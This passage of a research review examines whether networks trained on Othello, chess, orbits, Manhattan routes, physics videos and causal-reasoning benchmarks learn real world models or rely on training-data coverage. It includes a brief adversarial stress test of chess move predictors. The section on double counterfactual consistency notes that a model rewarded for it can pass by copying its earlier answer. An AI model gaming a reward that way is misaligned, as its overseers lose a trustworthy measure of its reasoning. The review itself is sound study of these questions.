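All three networks look excellent in the first two rows, but only the one trained on random walks could cope with detours. This supports the coverage explanation, because the training method was the same and the variety of routes made the difference. A shortest route never includes a recovery from a wrong turn, just as recordings of a good driver seldom do. The amount of data and the size of the network could also have contributed, since the random walks contained 39 times as much text as the shortest routes and the network trained on them was much larger. But more data of a similar kind did not help the network trained on routes with traffic, which was equally large and had 14 times as much text as the shortest-route network,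 yet coped no better with detours.

Even the random-walk network had no coherent map. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets implied by its routes, adding a false street only when a route could not follow a real one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors. About a fifth of its routes were invalid in this exercise, which paired starts and destinations differently from the training data. Still, the network completed 93% of its routes when detours replaced half of its turns, so its incoherent map did little harm under changes that the random walks had covered.

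The two versions of Othello-GPT differed in the same way. The version trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time and finished 99% of its games legally when such detours replaced 10% of its moves. The version trained on championship games never passed the test and finished 1% of its games legally. The difference in the amount of training data is a more serious problem for this comparison, since the random training set was more than a hundred times larger.

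### What the orbit model transferred

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a probe based on new tasks. A learner that has seen only a few examples must guess how to extend them, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favor some guesses over others. A network with a world model should extend examples according to the state of the world it models.

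For Othello, the inductive bias probe works like this. The researchers give each board a label, 0 or 1, by a coin flip. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves and record its answers for new sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same answer | same board)
distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

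Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no useful information. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game gave it no advantage. In four other designs, training on the game raised the first score and lowered the second. The trained networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both.

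This is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, because a network can use the board to find legal moves without relying on it by default for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks with better scores more easily learned new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

Their best-known experiment concerns planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. On our own solar system, with the true forces given for 1% of the points, its predictions were poor. In a larger test they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the predictions. The true law is

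F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

When the researchers gave a simpler model the true state, the search recovered the correct law. The strange formulas are best understood as a sign that the predictions followed no simple law, and they needn't correspond to anything the transformer calculates.

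One objection is that the transformer could not have learned a small planet's mass from its path, because the mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration and so has almost no effect on the path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the motion of both bodies. It did no better, and the search found F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so the failure to transfer has a cause other than missing information about mass.

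Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the way the positions were encoded. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. It learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a set of fuzzy clouds. In simpler experiments, the error in the map fell with the amount of data D and rose with the number of bins V, roughly as V^1.33 / D^1.15. Doubling the number of bins would require about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. This is a coverage problem, since every bin has to appear often enough. However, the benefit of more data slowed in larger experiments, and using far fewer bins helped much more.

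They then gave transformers the exact coordinates and added noise to past positions during training to keep small errors from accumulating. A transformer that could see 100 past positions learned the shape of each ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits. A linear probe could read the shape almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When the transformer could see only the last two positions, the probe read the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the shape (about 0.9).

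The equation of motion explains why. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

A network limited to two positions must compute the acceleration, or something equivalent, to predict accurately, so the limit builds part of Newton's theory into the model. The sun's gravitational strength was also the same in every orbit, which made the force easier to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian version would generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they only read the force from the activations and did not repeat the transfer test. On familiar orbits, the Kepler-like transformer was more accurate. Ordinary prediction training does not favor the causal description when a geometric one predicts better.

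In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained small networks on simulated collisions between two objects, including versions in which an object's velocity suddenly changed. Each network represented the situation as 192 numbers. A single edit to these numbers, along only four directions in that space, made a network predict the altered motion correctly for 12 steps without further help. The same edits could be combined to change both components of a velocity, and were more accurate when the training data included more kinds of altered motion. Edits to position failed the selectivity checks. The networks could therefore predict the effects of some interventions, but they had been trained on the results of similar ones.

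### Chess against an adversary

An average error rate can hide the few situations in which a network fails. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for these situations in chess. They call a network sound if it never responds to a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move. A single counterexample is enough to disprove soundness, but it can't be proved by playing successful games, however many there are.

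Their adversary plays white and always moves legally. Its strongest version examines each legal move and chooses the one after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. An attack succeeds if the network eventually makes an illegal move. The table gives the percentage of games in which this happened, for networks trained to predict the next move and allowed to choose among their four most likely predictions:

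| Training games | White plays random legal moves | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| 2 million random | 88.6 | 99.5 |
| 10 million random | 70.3 | 95.8 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 32.6 | 78.7 |
| 16 million by people online | 24.6 | 65.4 |

None of the networks was sound. On ordinary test games, those trained on the three largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. At those rates, if errors were independent, 1.5% to 17% of games would include an illegal move within 75 predictions. The attacks succeeded far more often than that, so they found positions where the networks erred more often than average.

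Larger training sets consistently helped. But unlike in Othello and Manhattan, the networks trained on purposeful games looked safer than those trained on random ones. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these networks avoid failures by playing good moves, which lead back to familiar positions. To test this, they started some games with random legal moves. When the network trained on online games always played its top choice, the strongest attack succeeded against it about 39% of the time from familiar openings, 67% after 10 random moves by each player, and 86% after 30. The network's apparent soundness therefore depended heavily on the coverage of its training data. Many networks also became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, the limit in the training data, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

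The experiment also gives a clear example of a network that seems not to use information a probe can read from it. A probe could read the board from the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity tried an attack that chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible, but it was often worse than random play at provoking illegal moves. In 81% of the cases where it did provoke an illegal move from the network trained on online games, the move was also illegal on the board the probe read. Training networks to output the board alongside their next move made them hardly any sounder.

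This is consistent with the Othello edits, which began in a middle layer. The chess probe read the last layer, where the board representation could be left over from earlier calculations. The chess researchers also did not edit that representation and check whether the predictions changed, so earlier layers may still use it.

### What evidence an interpretability claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more about the inside of a network than their evidence supports. They apply Pearl's three levels of questions to the network itself. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the model's activations, that association shows only that refusal can be read from them. An earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusal, like the severity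 of illness in the hospital example.

If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is interventional evidence about the edit's effect on the tested prompts. It does not establish that the researchers have found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks. A counterfactual answer, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular request it answered, may not apply to any other request.

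By this standard, the chess readings show that the board can be recovered, and the Othello edits show that changing the represented board changes the predicted moves in the positions tested. Neither identifies a unique mechanism. Joshi and colleagues add that the variation researchers observe limits what they can identify. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together, the method they discuss cannot separate the two in the activations. Interpretability research therefore has a coverage problem too, similar to that of the agent whose coin was always beside the wall.

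Results from small models also may not hold for large ones. Othello-GPT had 25 million adjustable numbers for one simple game, and *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that this much capacity may have led it to memorize rules. A language model has to share its capacity among a huge number of tasks, which might favour more general methods. It is also trained on descriptions of the same world in many forms, whereas the orbit model was trained only on coordinates.

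Vafa and colleagues gave larger language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases, even though the researchers checked just five further statements for each. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so this figure can't be used to judge their abilities. The result does show that a large model, like the small ones, can answer correctly and still treat the same state inconsistently.

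The single example of Othello-GPT is enough to prove that ordinary training can produce a world model that a network uses. Estimating how often this happens in large models would require testing those models directly. That is difficult because the board and street map tests relied on a complete set of rules, and even the inductive bias probe needs a researcher to specify the state.

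## Video generators and the laws of motion

Simple mechanics is another domain whose rules researchers know completely. A simulator based on the laws of motion can generate as many training videos as a network can use, and researchers can choose which speeds, sizes or combinations of objects to leave out. They therefore know exactly what the training data covered, which they never quite knew for CLIP's web images.

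In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this control to test the idea, put forward by OpenAI with its video generator Sora, that scaling up such models is a promising path to general simulators of the physical world.

### Inside and beyond the training range

Their videos show simple coloured shapes. In one task, a ball moves at constant speed. In another, two balls collide and bounce apart without losing energy, and in a third, a ball thrown sideways falls under gravity. The networks were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a video step by step. Each network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out every ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video.

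The training speeds ran from 1 to 4 and the radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The tests beyond this range used speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, unusually small or large balls, or both. For each video the researchers calculated

error = average of |velocity in the generated video − velocity under the true law|

over all balls and frames. On constant motion within the training range, the smallest network had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos. A network 14 times larger, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012. This is almost perfect, since measuring the velocity in correct videos already gives an error of 0.010.

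Beyond the range, the larger network's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data did not reliably help. A mid-sized network had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Errors were also much higher beyond the range for collisions and falling balls.

Difficulty reading speeds from pixels probably doesn't explain the failure. When Kang and colleagues also gave a network the starting state as numbers in the collision task, its error outside the training range rose slightly. With a description in words, the error rose considerably.

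The network's errors depended on which speeds were missing from the training videos. When the videos included only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, balls that started at a speed in between tended to drift towards one of those two ranges. With a narrower gap, the network got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, where two starting speeds vary, errors were low for missing pairs of speeds surrounded by training pairs and high for pairs outside them. The project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* concludes that the model interpolates well even from very sparse data, which is slightly overstated given the drift across the wide gap.

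### New combinations of familiar objects

A second set of experiments used more complicated scenes, in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which allows 70 combinations, or templates. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 templates and tested them on ten others. People then judged which of the generated videos broke the laws of physics:

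| Training templates | Training videos | Impossible videos, familiar templates | Impossible videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Size mattered too, as a network about a fifth as large produced 24% impossible videos on new templates after training on all 60.

This is strong evidence for the coverage explanation. The number of videos grew along with the number of templates, but volume alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the network trained on six templates already handled those six about as well as the networks trained on more templates handled theirs. The six templates also included every pair of object types, so training on each pair was not enough. The network needed many of the larger combinations before it could handle new ones. In the last row, training covered 60 of the 70 possible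 templates, so the new scenes were always similar to familiar ones.

### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues trained a video generator on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then showed it slower ones. The generated balls sped up towards the training range. When the training set also contained mirror images, so that some balls moved left, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round. No law of motion predicts this turn. It may have happened because the closest match in the training set was a fast ball moving left.

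They then trained networks on videos in which two attributes always went together, and tested them on new combinations. One network saw only red balls and blue squares in training. In all 1,400 tests, it turned red squares into red balls within moments and blue balls into blue squares. Another network, trained on fast blue balls and slow red ones, made slow blue balls move much too fast but never changed their colour. Across all such pairs, the networks gave priority to colour, then size, then speed, then shape. Some pairs caused few errors, and the networks got most new combinations of size and speed right.

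The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a square into a ball changes only the corners, while turning it from red to blue changes nearly every pixel. This explanation is supported by a further test with a ball and a ring, which differ in many more pixels than a ball and a square. A red ring became a red ball in some videos and a blue ring in others.

Training only on red balls and blue squares creates the same problem as training only on birds against blue sky. Every object in the training videos kept its shape, so the rule "shapes don't change" fitted the data, but so did "red things are balls". A few red squares would have ruled out the second rule. The networks clearly failed to learn something basic about objects, as the causal explanation claims, but the obvious remedy is more varied data.

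### Generators trained on real footage

Large video generators learn from vast collections of real footage, and nobody outside the companies knows what the training data left out. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents Physics-IQ, which tests these generators on 66 filmed experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The generator receives the beginning of each video and has to produce the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move with the real recording. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the recording as well as a second take of the same experiment would.

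The best of eight models scored 29.5 on the test. Sora scored 10.0, although its videos looked so realistic that a language model could hardly tell them from real ones (55.6% correct, where guessing gives 50%). Sora's score was low partly because it changed camera angles, which the test penalizes. Some errors looked like a return to common cases. For example, one model was given a red pool table and immediately turned it green.

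*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) reports that newer models are markedly better, but the original Physics-IQ benchmark had flaws. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings. After they corrected these problems and changed the scoring, the ranking of six newer models agreed only moderately with the old one (rank correlation 0.46). Sora 2 gained most from the better instructions, largely because its camera moved less. A model can therefore score low on the original test for reasons that have little to do with physics.

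*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark from July, tests single laws and several laws in turn, such as a slope that launches an object into the air. Models have to read the quantities in a labelled picture, identify the law and generate the motion. These are the scores of the five video generators, where 1 is perfect:

| | Gravity | Collisions | No net force | Several laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.389 |
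| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.235 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.200 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.183 |

Seedance 2.0 had the best overall score of the five, 0.473. The paper attributes the lower scores in the last column to the models' trouble carrying the speed and direction that result from one law into the next. But two of the five models did worse on gravity alone than on several laws combined. The scores also seem to include reading the labels and choosing a formula, so a crowded picture could lower them too. Seedance 2.0 scored only 0.315 on generating the motion itself.

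More direct evidence about state comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, who gave nine generators pictures of a ball on a track and changed only the track. Without friction, the ball's speed v at height h follows from its starting speed v₀ and starting height h₀:

v² = v₀² + 2g(h₀ − h)

A ball released from rest can't rise above its starting height, h₀, because v² would be negative there. In the generated videos, balls cleared 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than their starting point. The balls responded to bumps and dips but barely sped up on a long descent. In most of the models, the ball seemed to keep returning to a particular speed and to lose the effect of earlier slopes within a second. This resembles a set of local rules that don't track the ball's energy.

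Gravity also seemed 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in three-second clips than in eight-second ones. If a generator stretched the same event to fill the clip, the factor would be (8/3)², or about 7.1. When the prompt described the ball ending up in a tray, the ball got there in at least 98% of videos from six of seven models. Neutral wording lowered the rate by 33 to 96 percentage points. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had warned in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that an apple may fall in a video only because the prompt describes it falling.

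### Accidents that turned into routine

In November 2026, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues published *Dreaming in Distribution*, a study of 1,487 clips of real accidents, such as falls and kitchen mishaps. They marked the moment in each clip when the accident became unavoidable, and asked generators to continue from there. In some runs, the prompt included a warning, written by a language model that had seen only the footage up to that moment. People then judged whether the generated video showed the same event as the real one. The table gives the percentage that did:

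| | No warning | Warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0 | 62.2 |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8 | 19.4 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| PixVerse | 8.3 | 9.3 |

Without a warning, the generators usually continued with a routine action. For example, a child who had begun to stumble might keep running. Only one generator improved greatly with the warning, and its 62.2% is uncertain (95% interval: 46% to 78%). These ratings also cover only a subset of the clips. On the full set, two of the generators gained less than five points when scored by an automatic judge, but the judge's scores on this question matched people's ratings barely more than expected by chance.

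The footage given to Wan-2.7 contained enough clues for another model to write a useful warning, and Wan-2.7 could show the accident once it had that warning. Without it, Wan-2.7 apparently failed to predict the accident from the clues. Peddi and colleagues suggest that training has biased the generators toward calm, routine motion, which would be a coverage problem if accidents are rare in the training footage.

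The prompts may be another explanation. If captions in the training data usually mention a fall when there is one, a prompt that doesn't mention a fall is evidence that nobody will fall. This would be the confounding problem Ortega and colleagues described, because the caption writer had seen the ending and the user has not. More captioned footage of the same kind would not remove the problem.

### The limits of extrapolation

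The failure beyond the training range looks like the best evidence here that the network had not learned the underlying mechanism. In the constant-speed task, it only had to move the ball the same distance in each frame as in the one before, but after 3 million examples it still had not learned to do so at unfamiliar speeds.

But the examples could not have settled the matter by themselves. Consider two rules for a ball whose first frames show speed v:

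Under Rule A, an object continues at speed v. Rule B does the same if v is between 1 and 4, but otherwise changes the object's speed to the nearer of those two values.

Both rules produce identical videos for every speed in the training range, so no amount of data from that range can distinguish them. A learner needs a further assumption to prefer rule A, for example that the same law holds at all speeds. Kang and colleagues are right that scaling alone was insufficient, but it would be insufficient for any learner without such an assumption, whether it learned from videos or tables of numbers.

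A causal graph would not supply the assumption either, because an arrow from the ball's speed to its next position is compatible with both rules. There was also no confounder to remove, because the simulator set the starting speeds and sizes independently, as a randomized experiment would. The network lacked a formula that extends beyond the data. These results support the causal explanation if causal understanding includes knowing such formulas, but they are irrelevant to it if causal understanding means only knowing what influences what.

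People can build the assumption into the network. Limiting the orbit transformer to two past positions, for example, pushed it towards Newton's description. They can also put the assumption into the training signal, as *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) does by rewarding a generator for motion that obeys Newton's laws. Both methods require someone to know at least part of the law beforehand.

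Greater variety in the training data might also make a model more likely to learn rule A, even without examples at the missing speeds. Kawata and colleagues proved that varied training sequences led a network to a general rule even though a shortcut fitted the sequences equally well. Kang and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of simple motion, so their results don't show whether a mixture of many kinds would have this effect. The large generators were trained on far more varied motion, yet the balls in their videos still roll over barriers they should not be able to climb. This is evidence against relying on variety, though real footage may contain few balls that fail to get over a hill and roll back.

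## Language models on causal questions with unfamiliar names and rules

Text often includes the law that moving objects follow, while a video shows only the motion. For example, a language model trained on an encyclopedia's statement that air gets colder with altitude can answer a question about mountains without any temperature readings. Researchers disagree about whether such answers involve reasoning about causes.

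Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models don't understand causation. They accept Pearl's point that passive observation alone can't settle causal questions, but note that text contains causal facts people have already worked out. A model can learn that the words of a causal question tend to go with the words of its correct answer. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to lower the training error. They concede that this would be extremely difficult to prove.

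Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 97% at identifying which of two variables causes the other, 13 points above the best earlier method. They scored 92% on a counterfactual task, a gain of 20 points.

Both findings could be true. If asked whether altitude affects temperature, a model that has memorized the answer and a model that works it out will both answer yes, and more questions of this kind would not distinguish them. A useful test needs questions where memorization doesn't help or leads to the wrong answer.

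Zečević and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 causal questions. Six used invented words, for example stating that a "Quab" causes another invented thing and asking what follows. GPT-4 answered all six correctly. Its two errors were on questions that included real things, such as melting poles, where outside knowledge could interfere. The set is very small, and GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of the paper, but a model that only repeats facts would be expected to do worse on the questions with invented words.

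The conjecture also leaves out the worked reasoning that text contains. A model trained on many arguments of the form "X causes Y, and Y causes Z" could learn the pattern and apply it to Quabs. Its success would still come from data coverage, but the data would have covered a procedure instead of the particular fact.

### Causes from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger test, Corr2Cause, with more than 200,000 questions about variables named only by letters. In one of the simplest, A, B and C form a closed system, so nothing else influences them. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

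A and B are independent, so there is no arrow between them, while each must have a link to C. That leaves four possible graphs:

A → C → B,  A ← C ← B,  A ← C → B,  A → C ← B

In the first three graphs, A and B would be correlated, either because one influences the other through C or because C influences both. They are independent only in the last graph, so the answer is yes. If the question had involved only A and B, and they were correlated, the answer would be no, since either could be the cause.

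The conclusion depends on the system being closed, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects more than one of the variables. In a story that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate the question, A is eating junk food, B is watching television and C is obesity. In a real study, these correlations would not show that junk food causes obesity, because an unrecorded factor, such as income, might affect both.

About 85% of the correct answers are "no", so a model that always answers "no" is about 85% accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases it identifies. A model that always answers "yes" gets 26.4 out of 100. GPT-4 got 29.1, and the best of the 17 models got 33.4.

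Fine-tuning on 205,734 of the questions seemed to solve the problem. The researchers then changed the test in two ways. They reworded the conclusions, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and separately they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. These are the F1 scores of four fine-tuned models:

| | Original test | Reworded | Renamed |
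|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |

Changing the names or the wording doesn't affect the logic. The training questions, however, used a handful of sentence patterns and the same few letters, and phrases such as "a cause for" and "for D but" appeared mostly where the answer was no. Fine-tuning on more of these questions taught the models cues that worked only on questions of that kind, much as networks learned colour from Colored MNIST. The models may have failed because they never learned the procedure, as the causal explanation holds, or because their training lacked varied names, as the coverage explanation holds. Jin and colleagues kept the training set fixed, so their test doesn't show whether mixing the names and wordings would have been enough.

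These scores are now mostly out of date. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering, with no fine-tuning on Corr2Cause. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and the full version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6, more than twice GPT-4's score. When they split the task into four prompts, the two models' scores rose to 83.8 and 79.8. o3-mini made no errors in finding which variables were linked. It made most of its errors in the last step, deciding whether the proposed cause held in every graph that was still possible.

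In both versions, the prompts described the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. The results therefore show that the models could follow a causal procedure on meaningless letters, but not that they would have chosen it unprompted. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends the test to much deeper graphs with 18,000 new questions. The plainly prompted large model it uses for comparison is GPT-4, which scored 29.1, and this is weak evidence about newer models.

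### CLadder and its shortcuts

*CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a test by many of the same researchers, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each question starts as a causal graph and a formal query. A program calculates the yes-or-no answer, and a template turns the problem into ordinary language (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025). Some versions use nonsense words, and others use causal links that contradict common sense.

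The hospital example, with invented words in place of drug, severity and recovery, makes a typical intervention question. Dorn affects both wib and fesk, and wib affects fesk. Half of all cases have dorn. The chances of fesk are:

| | Without wib | With wib |
|---|---|---|
| Without dorn | 80% | 90% |
| With dorn | 30% | 40% |

Wib makes fesk more likely. Averaging over dorn, as over severity in the hospital example, gives a 65% chance of fesk with wib and 55% without it. But a solver can also get the right answer by comparing only the first two numbers, 80% and 90%, without knowing what a confounder is.

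Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that this shortcut works almost every time on CLadder's questions about average effects. Other question types have shortcuts too, such as those about colliders (common effects of two causes), where the wording alone determines the answer. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple combination of many decision trees, on superficial features such as the first two numbers and the presence of certain phrases. The table compares its accuracy with that of OpenAI's models, in percent. Guessing gives about 50. The last column covers questions about what would have happened under fixed rules.

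| | All types | Average effects | Colliders | Fixed-rule counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7 | 99.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

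Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered five models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. After they removed some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy was still 11 to 21 points above guessing. They conclude that the models had most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned shortcuts.

Their evidence shows that a high score on CLadder doesn't prove causal reasoning. Their explanation of the scores is less convincing, because the models' errors don't fit it. A model that had learned CLadder's shortcuts should find the collider questions easiest, since the random forest got every one right, yet two of the three models that reasoned did poorly on them. All three did well on the fixed-rule counterfactuals, where the random forest was no better than chance. Reasoning before answering also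 raised GPT-5.5's score on those questions by 24 points, which suggests that the model was working out at least some of the answers.

The results of the deletion tests also have an innocent explanation. The probabilities in a question often hint at the missing graph, and common sense can supply a fair guess at a missing number. The effects in CLadder's stories also tend to run in a consistent direction.

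Unfamiliar names made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's accuracy. It scored 94.7% on the new questions, 94.1% on the version with nonsense words, and 95.2% on the version that contradicts common sense. A model that relied on memorized facts about the world should have done badly on both versions.

When the models answered without reasoning, small changes to a question could sharply change their accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. Both questions asked for an overall probability. On questions of that type, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so this sensitivity may come partly from having to compute a weighted average in one step.

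On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions, the audit found that every language model without fine-tuning scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, while the random forest scored 79.1%. These results are hard to accept as they stand because *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.3% for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, which scored 50.4% in the audit, and 67.6% for a model with only 4 billion parameters. The audit's prompts asked for one-word answers, which may explain some of the gap. Until someone resolves the conflict, the CounterBench results can't show that success on CLadder fails to transfer.

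CLadder also has errors. Dai and colleagues checked 50 of its questions by hand and found problems in eight, such as missing conditions, ambiguous wording or wrong answers. If the rest of the questions are flawed at a similar rate, a score near 95% is slightly suspicious, because a model can only reach it by matching the answer key on most of the flawed questions. But the intended answers to those questions may often be easy to guess. CLadder can probably no longer measure how well the strongest models reason about causes.

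### Variety in causal training

Dai and colleagues also varied the training questions, which Corr2Cause did not do. Their system, UniCo, generates 18 types of questions across Pearl's three levels and presents each problem in symbols, as computer code or as a story. At first, 57.9% of its intervention and counterfactual questions could be answered with a simpler calculation from a lower level. For example, when nothing confounds a treatment, the observed difference equals the causal effect. They reduced the share of such questions to 37.9% to make models less likely to learn the simpler calculation.

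In one comparison, every training set had 5,000 examples. Training on a single form of question raised accuracy by 20.4 points on that form and by 7.6 on the other two. Training on a mixture raised accuracy by 23.7 points on average, more than the 19.2 points that specialized training gained on its own speciality, averaged over forms and levels. Since the training sets were the same size, the benefit came from variety.

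The models also improved on other tests, but by less. After training on the full set of 66,603 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 32.3 to 47.7 on Corr2Cause and from 71.2% to 79.0% on CLadder. This is good evidence for the coverage explanation, since ordinary training on varied questions improved performance on other kinds of questions. But the training questions were themselves about causal inference, and their answers came from exact causal calculations. The models learned a causal method from this data, much as the agent in Lampinen's study learned to experiment from recordings.

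### Changing the rules

Another way to make memory useless is to keep familiar words and change a rule. For example, in base nine, the left digit of a two-digit number counts nines instead of tens. To add 35 and 46, we first add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3, 4 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 82. A model that reverts to base ten will answer 81.

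The new rule has to be consistent with the rules left unchanged. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, give the example of supposing that 6 is a prime number and asking whether it is divisible by 2. The premise implies no, because a prime is divisible only by 1 and itself. But the ordinary rules of multiplication still apply, and they imply yes, because 6 is 2 × 3. A model that answers yes may have ignored the premise, or it may have resolved the contradiction by keeping the rules of multiplication. Base nine avoids this ambiguity because its rules are consistent with one another.

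Writing altered questions with known answers takes a lot of work, so Lin and colleagues propose a test that needs few of them, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if

first answer = third answer

For the sum above, the model might answer 81, switch to base nine and answer 82, then switch back and answer 81. The test doesn't check whether any answer is correct, so that it can measure the ability to make and reverse a change separately from ordinary accuracy.

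This makes the test easy to pass for the wrong reason, by ignoring both changes and answering 81 three times. Lin and colleagues recognize a version of this problem when the test is used as a reward in training, because the model can see its first answer while writing the third. They recommend stopping training early or running the three steps separately.

Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open models. On a well-known set of school mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorization. The gap may instead arise because the consistency test is harder, since the model has to invent a change, work out its effect and reverse it. In the examples they discuss, models often failed because they reversed the change incorrectly.

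The test was more useful for filtering answers. Lin and colleagues had the models try again until the first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This substantially improved most models' results on school problems with an inserted condition that changed the answer, but results on altered computer programs were mixed. The improvement required no new training, so the models already had some ability to follow a changed rule but used it unreliably. The study tested only small models, so it doesn't show how the strongest ones would do.

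### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test of whether a language model can produce something new, because no text contains their proofs. A model that finds such a proof can't be reciting it, even if a mathematician guided the work. Such a proof counts against the idea that a language model can only repeat what it has read, though it doesn't directly refute Zečević's narrower conjecture about causal facts.

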